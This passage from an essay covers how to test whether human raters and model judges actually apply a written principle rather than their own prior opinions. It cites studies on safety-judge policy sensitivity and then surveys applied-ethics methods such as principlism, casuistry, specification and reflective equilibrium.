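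People may stick to their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent, which makes the principle seem to have less effect than it does. The developer can instead randomly assign raters to judge with or without the principle's text, as Röttger and colleagues did with Twitter posts. This removes the pressure to be consistent, but it compares groups, so it doesn't show which raters' judgments the principle changed.

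A model judge doesn't remember earlier calls, so it can do both tasks, but the wording of the question matters. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested small models that check conversations against a list of rules. Removing the whole list lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points because the models called nearly everything safe. That answer is reasonable when a model is asked to find violations but given no rules, so it is little evidence of the model's own opinions. The developer should ask which response is better, not whether either breaks a rule.

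Li and colleagues also removed only the rule that a conversation had broken, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. In the remaining cases, it apparently judged the content unsafe without relying on the removed rule, although another rule on the list may sometimes have covered the same conduct.

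The effect of a written rubric also depends on what is being rated. When Murugadoss and colleagues replaced a request to rate "quality" with a full rubric, the judges' average correlation with human scores rose from 0.19 to 0.34 on one collection of stories, but only from 0.37 to 0.41 on a set of knowledge and problem-solving tasks.

Comparing a result with a baseline that leaves out the influence being tested can change what the result means. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models acted as conference chairs and decided whether to accept research papers. In one condition, three generic reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one specific review argued for it. The models sided with the three generic reviews 48% of the time. But they disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time when they saw only the paper, so the reviews added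 about 17 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the models a list of duties, including one to weigh evidence rather than count votes. With these duties, the models followed the majority 28% of the time, whereas they disagreed 34% of the time when they had the duties but saw only the paper. On average, the majority no longer swayed the models, though someone who saw only the 28% would think it did. The duties also made the models less likely to follow a majority whose reviews were specific (91%, down from 99%), so it is worth testing an instruction on cases that were already going well.

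### An irrelevant text and a plain repeat

Reading a page of rules may make raters slower or stricter whatever the rules are. To check for this, the developer can replace the principle with an irrelevant text, such as a guideline on how to write dates. If the verdicts change as much as they did under the principle about care and paternalism, that principle's content probably didn't cause the change. The test can mislead if raters suspect a trick or try to work out how the date guideline applies, so the substitute should be similar in length and tone and look like an ordinary part of the instructions.

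*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* includes a milder version of this test. The researchers added version numbers and notes about a review committee to a safety policy but left the rest unchanged. This changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of each judge's verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter.

Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because a judge that receives exactly the same prompt twice doesn't always give the same answer. The developer should therefore measure how often verdicts change on a plain repeat and subtract that rate:

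$$\Delta = P(\text{verdict changes with the text}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a repeat})$$

GPT-5.4 mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on a repeat run, even at temperature 0. It changed about 8% when the researchers reworded the policy without altering its meaning, so the rewording accounts for only about one percentage point. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4% after rewording but only 0.7% on a repeat run. The rewording therefore affected GPT-5.4 mini less, even though it changed more of its verdicts in both tests.

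Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the beginning had the largest effect, up to 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 after the subtraction. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed no extra changes from rewording. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in DynaGuard, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 74% when they shuffled the order of the rules.

Human raters need a repeat too, with a long enough gap that they don't simply remember their answers.

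### Swapping in a rival principle

A stronger test replaces the principle with another that a reasonable developer might have adopted. A cautious developer might write "Don't comment on users' personal decisions unless they ask", while a franker one might write "Tell users about serious risks, even if they don't ask." The rater should choose the resignation letter alone under the first principle and the letter with warnings under the second. If the rater's choice changes to match the principle, the rater is using the text, at least in that case.

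The rival principle should be legitimate because the judge model may refuse to apply a reversed principle such as "prefer the response that treats the user with contempt", or may treat it as a mistake. The developer would then record that the judge had ignored the principle, although it might follow any principle that someone would seriously write.

For this test, the developer needs to count the verdicts that change when the principle changes, and check their direction. Agreement between raters is the wrong measure. Suppose that under caution, six of ten raters choose the letter alone and four choose the letter with warnings. Under frankness, every rater switches, so four choose the letter alone and six choose the letter with warnings. Agreement is the same, and kappa may not rise either, although the new principle has changed all ten verdicts.

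In *Policy-Invariant?*, five judges changed between 32% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 71% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of their verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 59%. Of the 516 changes in total, 515 went from unsafe to safe. All five rates of change were far above the repeat rates, so the judges were responding to the policies.

It is less clear that they changed the right verdicts. The 200 conversations came from a benchmark where people had labelled each one under a strict and a lenient standard. For the study's main sample, the researchers chose conversations so that the two labels differed in half of them. If the 200 had the same mix, DeepSeek changed at least 41 verdicts on conversations that people had labelled the same under both standards.

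A judge can also fail a swap test through incompetence. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversing a criterion changed the verdict of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in fewer than a third of cases. Another test kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to meet it with one written to break it. The model gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the responses may not have met or broken the criterion as intended, but if a judge often misses the difference between a good and a bad answer, its failures with reversed criteria are weak evidence of a prior opinion.

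The same researchers also tested a classifier that saw only the criterion, not the response, and it predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. This may mean that certain wording makes the judge more likely to say "yes", but the classifier could also have learned which criteria are harder to meet, which wouldn't require any bias in the judge. For example, a response is more likely to fail "names the correct initial dose" than "is polite".

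An ordinary reward model can't be given a swap test because it doesn't take a principle as input. Some reward models do take a written principle along with the response. One of them, *RewardAnything* (2025), performed about as well as GPT-4.1 on its developers' test of following principles. *RLBFF* (2025) provides another test, made up of 487 comparisons in which one response meets a stated principle and the other doesn't. A judge gets credit for a comparison only if it chooses correctly with the responses in both orders. But the principles concern faults such as incorrect information and repetition, so a judge could often choose correctly from its prior alone.

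*Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judging answers about images, includes pairs where one criterion favours the first response and another favours the second. A judge that ignores the criteria and always picks the response it likes will be right under one and wrong under the other, so it can't score above 50% on such pairs. Similarly, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps the image and changes the policy so that the correct verdict flips. Neither test requires the developer to measure the judge's prior opinion, since one of the two correct verdicts must go against it.

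### Recruiting raters with opposed opinions

For the first test, the developer can recruit equal numbers of raters who like the warnings and raters who don't, and give everyone the principle. If both groups then choose the same letter, a shared prior opinion can't explain their agreement. If they remain as divided as before, either the principle is unclear or the raters are disregarding it.

It is better to select raters by their verdicts on similar cases than by age, race or nationality. In the study by Sap and colleagues, raters' beliefs about race predicted their ratings much better than their own race did.

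The two groups' ratings can move closer together even if nobody reads the principle. Some people who chose the letter with warnings may have been almost indifferent, and would choose the other letter if asked again. Since the developer grouped people by their first answer, a second round will bring the groups closer by chance. The developer can measure this effect with a control group that rates twice without the principle. The groups may also agree on something the principle's writers never intended, such as allowing exactly one sentence of warning, so the developer has to check what they agreed on.

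The developer can't assume that model judges from different companies have different opinions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that models from the same family agreed with each other about as much as models from different families did. Here too, the developer should choose judges by the verdicts they give without seeing the principle.

### Conflict cases

The most expensive test needs conflict cases, where the prior opinion and the reference reading point to different responses. Without them, overall accuracy can be very misleading. Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases and the two coincide on 800:

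| Rater | Correct on the 800 | Correct on the 200 conflict cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads the principle | 800 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80.0% |
| Partly follows the principle | 736 (92%) | 80 (40%) | 81.6% |
| Follows the principle, with occasional slips | 736 (92%) | 184 (92%) | 92.0% |

The first two raters differ by 1.6 points overall, which is less than the margin of error for a sample of this size, but by 40 points on the conflict cases. The second rater makes careless mistakes in 8% of the easier cases. At that rate, someone who followed only their prior opinion would get about 16 of the 200 conflict cases right. The second rater got 80 right, so the principle had some effect, but they still sided with their prior opinion in 60% of them.

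To write a conflict case, the developer can start with a case where the rater's prior opinion and the principle lead to the same rating, then change a fact that affects only the rating under the principle. Adding the work visa to the resignation request does this for a rater who dislikes warnings. That rater will probably agree with the reference reading of the original request, but may still dislike the explanation that the visa holder needs. For a rater who likes warnings, the original request is already a conflict case. Changing only one fact also keeps the two cases similar in difficulty; otherwise, a low score on the conflict cases might only mean that they were harder.

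Mistakes in recording prior opinions can inflate scores on this test. Suppose the developer records 10% of them wrongly. Of the 200 real conflict cases, 180 will still look like conflicts, and so will 80 of the other 800 cases. The rater who never reads the principle will get those 80 right, scoring 31% (80 of 260), which is close to the 40% of the rater who partly follows the principle. Asking for the opinion more than once, and keeping only the cases where it stays the same, would remove many of these errors.

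### Estimating the weight of each influence

A regression can estimate how much the reference reading and the prior opinion each contribute to a rater's verdicts. Let $V$ be the verdict, $R$ the reference reading and $P$ the prior opinion, each coded as 1 for one response and −1 for the other:

$$V = \beta_0 + \beta_R R + \beta_P P + \varepsilon$$

On the 800 cases where $R = P$, this becomes

$$V = \beta_0 + (\beta_R + \beta_P)R + \varepsilon$$

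These cases can determine only the sum of the two weights. For the rater who partly follows the principle, and whose errors favour neither response, the sum is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. The data would look the same whether all of that came from the principle or from the prior opinion.

On the 200 conflict cases, $P = -R$, so $\beta_R - \beta_P = 0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$. The two equations together give $\beta_R = 0.32$ and $\beta_P = 0.52$. For the rater who never reads the principle, $\beta_R = 0$ and $\beta_P = 1$. Developers would usually use logistic regression for verdicts with only two possible values, but that also requires conflict cases.

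The estimates are more reliable if the reference reading and the prior opinion disagree in half the cases, because the two are then uncorrelated. *Judge AI* (2026) uses this kind of design to study a criminal appeal, separately varying whether precedent favours upholding the conviction and whether the defendant is sympathetic. The four resulting versions of the case let the researchers measure the effect of precedent with sympathy balanced.

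The weights are averages, so they may hide differences between subjects. A rater who always follows the principle in employment cases and never in medical ones could have the same weights as a rater who follows it inconsistently in every subject. The developer should therefore also compare results by subject.

### Who sets the reference reading

How the principle's writers interpret it is an opinion too. If they find unrequested warnings insulting, they may call the warnings paternalistic for that reason, and a rater who scores 40% on the conflict cases may simply disagree with them. However, a developer, unlike a rater, is entitled to decide what its own principle requires. The writers also record the reference reading before the ratings begin and give reasons, so other people can dispute it.

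The wording still has to convey that reading. The developer can check this by giving the principle to people who had no part in writing it and asking them what its writers meant, rather than what they themselves think best. If these readers can't work out the reference readings, raters' low scores on the conflict cases are evidence that the text is at fault rather than the raters. A swap test depends less on exact readings, since the developer only has to know which way a verdict should change.

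Some methods for improving a rubric build raters' opinions into it. *PReMISE* (2026) keeps a criterion only if the responses people preferred score higher on it in a large enough share of comparisons. That is sensible when the aim is to predict preferences. But if most people like warnings and the developer wants fewer of them, this procedure would remove the criterion that discourages them. The new rubric would match the ratings better because raters would no longer have to go against their opinions to follow it.

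Xie and colleagues had a related difficulty. They used the conference's real decisions as a reference but did not treat them as proof of a paper's quality. In a small pilot, two annotators read four papers and checked claims from the specific reviewer and from one of the three generic reviewers. Both annotators rated more of the specific reviewer's claims accurate. But when they compared the two sides overall, one annotator judged the majority better grounded on all four papers and the other on three. A model may therefore have had good reason to follow the majority.

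### Mixed panels, written reasons and adjudication

If the tests show that prior opinions are driving the ratings, a mixed panel can stop one opinion from dominating, but it doesn't make anyone follow the principle. If half the panel likes the warnings and half doesn't, the reward model will learn that the two letters are about equally good, whatever the principle requires. The panel's main use is to show the developer which cases need a ruling.

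Panels of different models have brought little improvement over a single judge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) combined judges from seven model families and measured how well their scores separated preferred responses from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The panel scored 0.726 on one dataset and 0.784 on another, while a single judge scored 0.722 and 0.779. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found no benefit from juries of diverse models, possibly because the models made the same errors. Neither result rules out a benefit from choosing judges with opposing opinions.

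Raters can also write down their reasons and cite the passage they relied on, which helps a reviewer find mistakes but doesn't prevent them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested model judges that had the option of labelling the evidence on a claim as conflicting. When the evidence did conflict, some judges still ruled for one side. In most of those cases, the judge had listed evidence against its own verdict in the same answer, though two open models did so less often (47% and 35%). A developer can automatically send such verdicts for review, and can do the same when a rater notes that the principle favours one response but chooses the other.

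In adjudication, someone settles the cases on which raters disagree. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a careful version in which three annotators judged whether each claim was true and how important it was, and recorded the passage they relied on. Where their labels didn't settle a claim, two more people discussed it and decided. The work cost about $7.50 per claim. When another two annotators relabelled 50 claims, both of their labels matched the original on 94% of claims for truth and 96% for importance. The new annotators saw the passage used in the original judgement, which probably raised the agreement on truth.

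Adjudicators have prior opinions too, so a pair with opposed views is safer than two people who think alike. They should explain their ruling in terms of the principle, so that the developer can add it to the guidance. Adjudication normally starts with a disagreement, but raters who share an opinion may never disagree, so the developer should also give the adjudicators some unanimous cases, especially known conflict cases.

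### Training judges to notice changes in the text

A developer can also train a model judge to rely on a policy's text, but training it on only one policy can have the opposite effect. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a model trained to screen images under a policy at one extreme of a range of five. It learned to call every image safe and scored 0% under the other four policies. Reinforcement learning reduced this problem, but the models still depended heavily on the policy used in training.

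In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 10,939 examples with policies of one to 100 rules. Some examples change a rule or an agent's behaviour so that the correct verdict changes, while others only reorder or renumber the rules, so the verdict should stay the same. Li and colleagues also varied the list of rules throughout training so that their model could not memorise the list or its order. Their model averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests of written policies. These methods teach a judge to notice when a rule changes, but the judge may still interpret "paternalistic" in its own way.

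### Questions of fact

Instead of asking for a verdict, the developer can ask raters factual questions and work out the verdict from the answers. In the resignation example, the questions might be:

1. Has the user already mentioned the risk?
2. Did the user ask for advice?
3. Does the response warn about that risk?

The response is paternalistic if the answers are yes, no and yes. A rater who thinks it foolish to quit without another job can answer all three questions without letting that opinion decide the case. The developer's opinion still affects the rule that turns the answers into a verdict, but the rule is written down and applies to everyone.

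People often agree much more on factual questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators labelled 240 short texts about bushfires. They agreed on all 240 when judging whether a text said outright that police had arrested people for arson, but on only 126 when judging whether it was "responsive" (kappa 0.12). The researchers dropped an analysis that depended on the "responsive" label. Annotators can still disagree on narrow questions, though. Kappa was 0.56 on whether a text overstated someone's legal status.

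Xie and colleagues tried this repair after their annotators disagreed about labels. In another part of the study, models wrote court rulings after reading a lawyer's false statement about the case. Annotators originally judged whether a ruling had adopted or corrected the error. The new guideline had them judge whether the ruling, in its own voice, gave the lawyer's version or the one in the court record, and whether it called the lawyer's statement wrong. Two new annotators agreed on six of 10 rulings (kappa 0.42) and, in a similar task with reports of witness evidence, on nine of 12 items (kappa 0.50). A third reader settled the remaining cases. The samples are too small to show an improvement, but they show that annotators can still disagree often when the questions are factual.

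Factual questions can also produce harsher verdicts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group, who did not see the rule, said which features each item had, and the researchers counted a violation if any was present. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group assessed every item.

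The factual answers implied more violations under all four rules. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. It remained when the researchers told the first group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes suited an office or school. Models trained on the factual labels were also more likely to flag items that people judging directly had accepted. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding errors to 20–40% of the training labels.

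Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their verdict could harm someone. Arithmetic may explain part of the gap. If participants wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, an item with none of the three has a 14% chance of counting as a violation. People in the first group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, but that may not mean more than arithmetic is involved. People in the second group marked features to justify their verdict, so those who found no violation probably marked none.

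The harsher labels are not necessarily worse. Balagopalan and colleagues count the direct judgements as correct because they want automated systems to judge as people do. But a developer may want raters to apply a text even where their own judgement would be more lenient. Cisco's annotators in effect gave people who pirate films the benefit of the doubt, and factual questions might have prevented this. For the principle about care and paternalism, though, overly harsh labels could train a model to leave out warnings that users need.

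A developer can compare the two methods by asking some raters for both the facts and a direct verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between verdicts given before and after assessing the facts, so asking for both probably does little harm. If the facts imply a violation but the rater sees none, either the rule lacks an exception or the rater is being more lenient than the text allows. The developer can check the case against the reference reading to decide whether to change the rule or correct the rater.

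## How applied ethics gets from principles to cases

Applied ethicists, who work on practical moral questions, also have to choose between changing a principle and correcting a verdict when the two conflict. Much of their debate has been about medicine, where hospital staff need a decision about a particular patient, often soon.

### Four principles for medicine

In the 1970s, the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress grouped the moral considerations that matter in medicine under four principles. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), sets them out:

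- **Respect for autonomy:** respect people's capacity to make their own decisions.
- **Nonmaleficence:** avoid causing harm.
- **Beneficence:** provide benefits, and balance them against risks and costs.
- **Justice:** distribute benefits, risks and costs fairly.

Beauchamp and Childress take their four principles from "the common morality", the norms that all reasonable people supposedly share, and from the traditions of medical practice, rather than from a philosophical system. Some critics deny that such a shared morality exists. Childress and Beauchamp were still answering them in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021), 42 years after the first edition of their textbook.

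The principle "show care for the user without being paternalistic" combines two of the four principles, beneficence (showing care) and respect for autonomy (avoiding paternalism). Doctors long put beneficence first. Beauchamp quotes Thomas Percival, a British physician who wrote in 1803 that patients lose their right to the truth if a truthful answer might kill them. Respect for autonomy became prominent in medical ethics much later.

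None of the four principles is absolute, and they have no fixed order of priority. Each states a firm obligation that someone may set aside only when another obligation outweighs it. A doctor may be justified in breaking a confidence to protect someone from violence, but not for convenience.

### Deduction and balancing

The simplest way to get from a principle to a verdict is deduction. For example, if paternalistic responses are wrong and this response is paternalistic, then this response is wrong. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the response is paternalistic, and raters who disagreed about the resignation letters disagreed about whether the warnings were paternalistic.

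The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives two more reasons why deduction isn't enough. A theory that captures the complexity of moral life will contain conflicts, and its priority rules are unlikely to settle them all. And when a theory implies something unacceptable about a concrete case, people may reasonably reject the theory instead of accepting the verdict.

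Ethicists who balance principles ask which obligation matters more in the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress's textbook allows a person to override an obligation only if, among other conditions, they have good reasons, have no morally better alternative, and infringe the obligation as little as the purpose allows. Under the last condition, a one-sentence warning is easier to justify than a paragraph if it informs the user just as well.

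*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (DeMarco and Ford, 2006) gives the example of parents who refuse treatment for their child on religious grounds. If the child will certainly die without the treatment, and it carries little risk or burden, saving the child outweighs the parents' authority. If the benefit were smaller or the burden heavier, the answer might be different. Risk, harm and burden all vary by degree, and DeMarco and Ford think balancing can account for these differences better than a fixed rule can.

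The philosopher Henry Richardson objects that balancing principles tends to hide people's real reasons and can be "an excuse for laziness". DeMarco and Ford reply that people who balance can and should state their reasons. This answers the charge of laziness, but two people can state the same reasons and still weigh them differently. If a rater says only that care outweighed respect, other people can't tell how to reach the same verdict.

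### Specification

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), Richardson proposed that ethicists resolve a conflict between two norms by rewriting one of them instead of weighing them against each other. The new version adds details such as where, when, how, by whom and to whom the norm applies.

Beauchamp, who adopted the method, illustrates it with doctors who also do research. As researchers they have obligations to future patients, and as doctors they owe their present patients the best care. An ethicist could specify that doctors may not use their own patients in research. If this rule would block research that benefits everyone, the ethicist could instead let doctors take both roles, provided they tell patients about the conflict of interest.

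Richardson also gives a test of whether a new norm really specifies an old one. If $A(N)$ is the set of actions that satisfy a norm $N$, then $N'$ can be a specification of $N$ only if

$$A(N') \subseteq A(N)$$

Everything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the original. Beauchamp and Childress once offered "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document in which people say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. DeMarco and Ford point out that a patient might change their mind and become incapacitated before updating the document. Following the directive would then satisfy the new norm without respecting the patient's autonomy, so the norm fails the test.

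Rewriting a principle for raters resembles specification, and the same test can catch bad revisions: any response that satisfies the new wording should also satisfy the old one. The automated loop's revised rule on torture fails this test, because a pasta recipe satisfies the new wording but arguably doesn't meet the old duty to oppose torture. A developer could search for such responses before accepting a new wording, though low entropy gives no reason to do so.

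The test is less useful when the meaning of the original wording is in dispute. Suppose a developer rewrites the principle about care and paternalism to allow warnings only about serious risks that the user seems not to know about. To apply the test, the developer has to judge whether every response that satisfies the new version also avoids paternalism. That depends on what "paternalistic" means, which is the uncertainty that led to the rewrite.

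### A severely ill newborn

Richardson applied specification to a case in which the parents of a severely malformed newborn ask the hospital to withhold food and water. Three norms conflict. One forbids deliberate killing, one requires respect for parents' reasonable choices, and one requires medical staff to benefit the people in their care.

He specifies the norm against killing. Under his version, it is generally wrong to kill innocent people who have attained self-consciousness, and generally wrong to kill those who could develop it, unless they would be better off dead. It is not generally wrong to kill human beings in neither position. He also narrows the norm about parents, so that staff should respect their reasonable choices as long as these respect the child's rights.

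Carson Strong, a defender of casuistry, tested these norms on a more detailed case. A girl has trisomy 18, a chromosome disorder, with serious heart defects and an oesophagus that doesn't reach her stomach. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and if she survives, she will have severe mental disabilities. Her parents refuse to let her have surgery, food or water.

Richardson's norms don't settle this case. Someone still has to decide whether the child could develop self-consciousness and whether she would be better off dead. If she has a right to the surgery, the parents' choice doesn't respect it, but whether she has that right is part of what the staff need to know. DeMarco and Ford add that the norm about parents gives any right of the child complete priority, which hides a choice that needed a defense. Similarly, the weights in the resignation rubric settled the conflict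 between care and restraint.

### Arguing from settled cases

Casuistry starts from cases instead of principles. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), where they argue that moral understanding lies primarily in recognising clear examples of cruelty or kindness, for instance. Casuists call such examples paradigm cases, and they decide a new case by asking which paradigm it resembles most in the respects that matter. Before judging an action, medieval Catholic casuists described it fully by asking who did it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. Richardson adds nearly the same details to a norm.

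For the girl with trisomy 18, Strong chose two paradigms in which the baby has the same defect of the oesophagus:

| | Klinefelter's syndrome | Trisomy 18 | Anencephaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | high | 10% for the first year | extremely poor |
| Mental abilities | IQ 10–15 points lower than otherwise expected | severe disability | no prospect of awareness |
| Verdict when parents refuse treatment | treat anyway | in dispute | respect the refusal |

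Strong judges the girl's case to be closer to anencephaly, in which most of the brain is missing, because she has a low chance of survival and a severe disability. Under his method, her parents may therefore refuse treatment.

DeMarco and Ford think the paradigms contribute little. Strong's argument relies on the child's chance of survival and likely mental abilities, and he could have cited these without mentioning another baby. That seems too harsh, because the paradigms do show which facts matter and roughly how extreme they have to be. But many cases lie between the two paradigms, and being closer to one doesn't show that a case should be judged the same way. To find where the judgment changes, a casuist needs paradigms much closer to the disputed case, and people are less likely to agree on those.

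Beauchamp's main criticism of casuistry is that facts alone never produce a verdict. If one person will die without another's bone marrow, nothing follows about what the other person should do until someone adds a value, such as a duty to help others survive. He argues that casuists rely on principles of this kind whenever they decide that two cases are alike. He also blames casuistry's decline after 1650 on rival casuists' ability to justify opposite conclusions by choosing different analogies.

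Comparing two cases that differ in one fact doesn't fully settle whether that fact matters. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a man who will inherit a house if his young cousin dies. He finds the boy unconscious in the bath. In one version he turns on the tap and drowns him, and in the other the tap is already running and he waits while the boy drowns. Rachels argued that the two are equally bad, so the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. Shelly Kagan replied that a fact can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Similarly, when a risk is obvious, it might not matter whether the user asked for advice, but when the risk is hidden, it might matter a great deal. A developer who compared only one pair of cases would miss this.

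Casuistry can work even when people disagree about principles. Toulmin drew this lesson from the US commission that wrote rules for research on human subjects in the 1970s. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Value of Consensus* (1995), which quotes him, the 11 commissioners agreed on their conclusions, but each gave different reasons, with the Catholics citing Catholic principles and the humanists citing humanist ones. But people who agree on a verdict for different reasons may disagree about the next case.

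The two camps later came closer to agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jonsen came to accept that principles help justify verdicts, and Beauchamp and Childress accepted that cases help form principles.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls described a method for revising principles and judgements together. It begins with considered judgements, the moral convictions that people hold most confidently and think least biased. Beauchamp's examples include the wrongness of racial discrimination and religious intolerance. The ethicist looks for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the ethicist may revise either, and continues until the principles and judgements support each other.

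Suppose an ethicist starts with the principle "don't warn people about decisions they have already made". It fits the original resignation request, but not the request from the user whose work visa depends on the job. The ethicist changes it to "don't warn people about risks they already know". Then another user says they are halfway through cancer treatment and know they will lose their health insurance. The new principle rules out a warning, but the ethicist still wants to give one. They can add an exception for grave risks, or conclude that the wish to warn was paternalistic and give it up.

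Reflective equilibrium differs from fitting principles to ratings because it also allows judgments about cases to be revised. The PReMISE method, for example, drops a criterion from the rubric when people's preferences don't support it, but never changes the preferences.

Critics including Richard Brandt and Peter Singer objected that the method may only make people's initial opinions more coherent, even when those opinions are prejudices. Rawls had invited this objection by comparing the method with linguistics, where researchers look for the rules behind native speakers' sense of what is grammatical. *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics* (1990) notes that some philosophers found the comparison inconsistent with the idea that ethics is objective. A community's shared habits may determine what is grammatical in its dialect, but not whether it treats people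 fairly.

Norman Daniels answered in 1979 by distinguishing narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. The narrow version matches only principles and judgements about cases with each other. The wide version also brings in background theories, such as accounts of what a person is or what role morality plays in society. Some of the support for these theories must come from outside the judgements being tested, or the theories would only repeat those judgements. For the resignation letter, relevant background might include evidence on whether people absorb unrequested warnings, and a view of what an adviser owes someone who hasn't asked for advice.

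Daniels's reply shows that people can reason their way out of an opinion, but it doesn't show that they usually will. The outcome also depends on who takes part. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, warns that when doctors decide together what the principles mean, they may entrench their own point of view. Annoni's example is the World Medical Association's international code of ethics, which the profession mainly wrote and approved for itself. A developer whose staff settle every reference reading runs the same risk.

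### Whether the four principles are only a checklist

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 to criticize Beauchamp and Childress. They said the four principles are chapter headings, useful for remembering what to think about but not for deciding what to do. In a phrase Annoni quotes, such principles provide "a guide only when no guide is needed". The principle of justice, for example, requires fair distribution but doesn't specify which distributions are fair.

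They also objected that no theory connects the four principles. Utilitarians can settle a conflict by asking which action produces the most welfare, but someone using the four principles can favour autonomy in one case and beneficence in the next, and cite a principle for each decision. Two people can also specify the same principle in opposite ways, and the framework provides no impartial test of who is right.

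Beauchamp accepts that the principles are abstract starting points, but argues that more specific rules conflict too and that no system can foresee every conflict. Gert's own system supports Beauchamp's argument. It asks people to describe a case in terms that everyone can understand, then to consider what would happen if everybody knew that such conduct was allowed. If some people would favour allowing it and others wouldn't, Gert classes the conduct as controversial and allows people to disagree about it. The resignation letter would probably be classed as controversial.

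Annoni thinks Beauchamp and Childress explain how their principles get their content but not why that content should have authority. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that nobody can specify or balance the principles without some account of what is good for people. These objections matter less for rating AI than for medicine, because a developer can tell raters what its principle requires without having a moral theory. But the developer does need a justification when the public asks why its models should follow that principle.

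Gert also separates moral rules, which forbid causing harm and apply to everyone all the time, from moral ideals, which encourage people to help but which nobody can follow without limit. In his view, beneficence and respect for autonomy mix the two. Beauchamp and Childress reply that some help is obligatory, as when a child collapses in someone's arms, and Annoni adds that doctors have duties to help because of their role. A developer could still use the distinction to state whether "show care" is a requirement for every response or an ideal that earns extra credit. If it is an ideal, leaving warnings out of the letter does not break a rule.

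### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy rejects the assumption that moral judgement needs principles. His view, particularism, is that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case but count for nothing, or even against it, in another, so a principle that gives the fact a fixed role will be wrong in some cases. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy says it is no reason at all if they stole the book from a library.

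The standard reply to particularism is that people who reliably tell right from wrong by looking at ordinary facts must know, at least implicitly, some regularities that connect those facts to right and wrong, and that principles put those regularities into words. Dancy sets out this argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* entry in order to reject it. A particularist can answer that people learn to recognise a good joke from examples, even though nobody has written down the formula.

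Principles may be worth having even if Dancy is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* distinguishes standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide. Dancy's argument is mainly about standards. A guide can be useful if it is right most of the time, so "return what you borrow" is a good guide despite the stolen book. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* points out that a framework with several principles, none of them absolute, is less exposed to such objections than a theory that reduces all morality to one value.

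Particularism suggests a limit on rubrics. If a criterion has a fixed weight, "warns about a known risk" lowers the score by the same amount in every conversation, even when the user is halfway through cancer treatment and the warning may be kind.

### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Legal philosophers have argued over what judges do when a rule's text doesn't settle a case. H. L. A. Hart said that general terms have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Better drafting can't remove all such uncertainty, because lawmakers have two handicaps, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes as "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They don't know what cases will arise, so they haven't decided what they want in them. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they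 had no reason to consider how much quiet to give up for children's pleasure until someone brought a toy car.

In such cases, Hart thought, judges have to make a choice that the law hasn't made. Ronald Dworkin argued instead that when no rule settles a case, judges are still bound by principles and have to weigh them. In a New York case of 1889, a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. That principle isn't always decisive, since in many places someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its legal owner.

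Dworkin later argued that judges should look for the principles that both fit past decisions and justify them best. Fit alone may not be enough. In an English case he discussed, a woman suffered severe shock when she saw her injured family in hospital, hours after a road accident. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene. More than one principle was consistent with those decisions, but only some of these principles would have entitled her to compensation.

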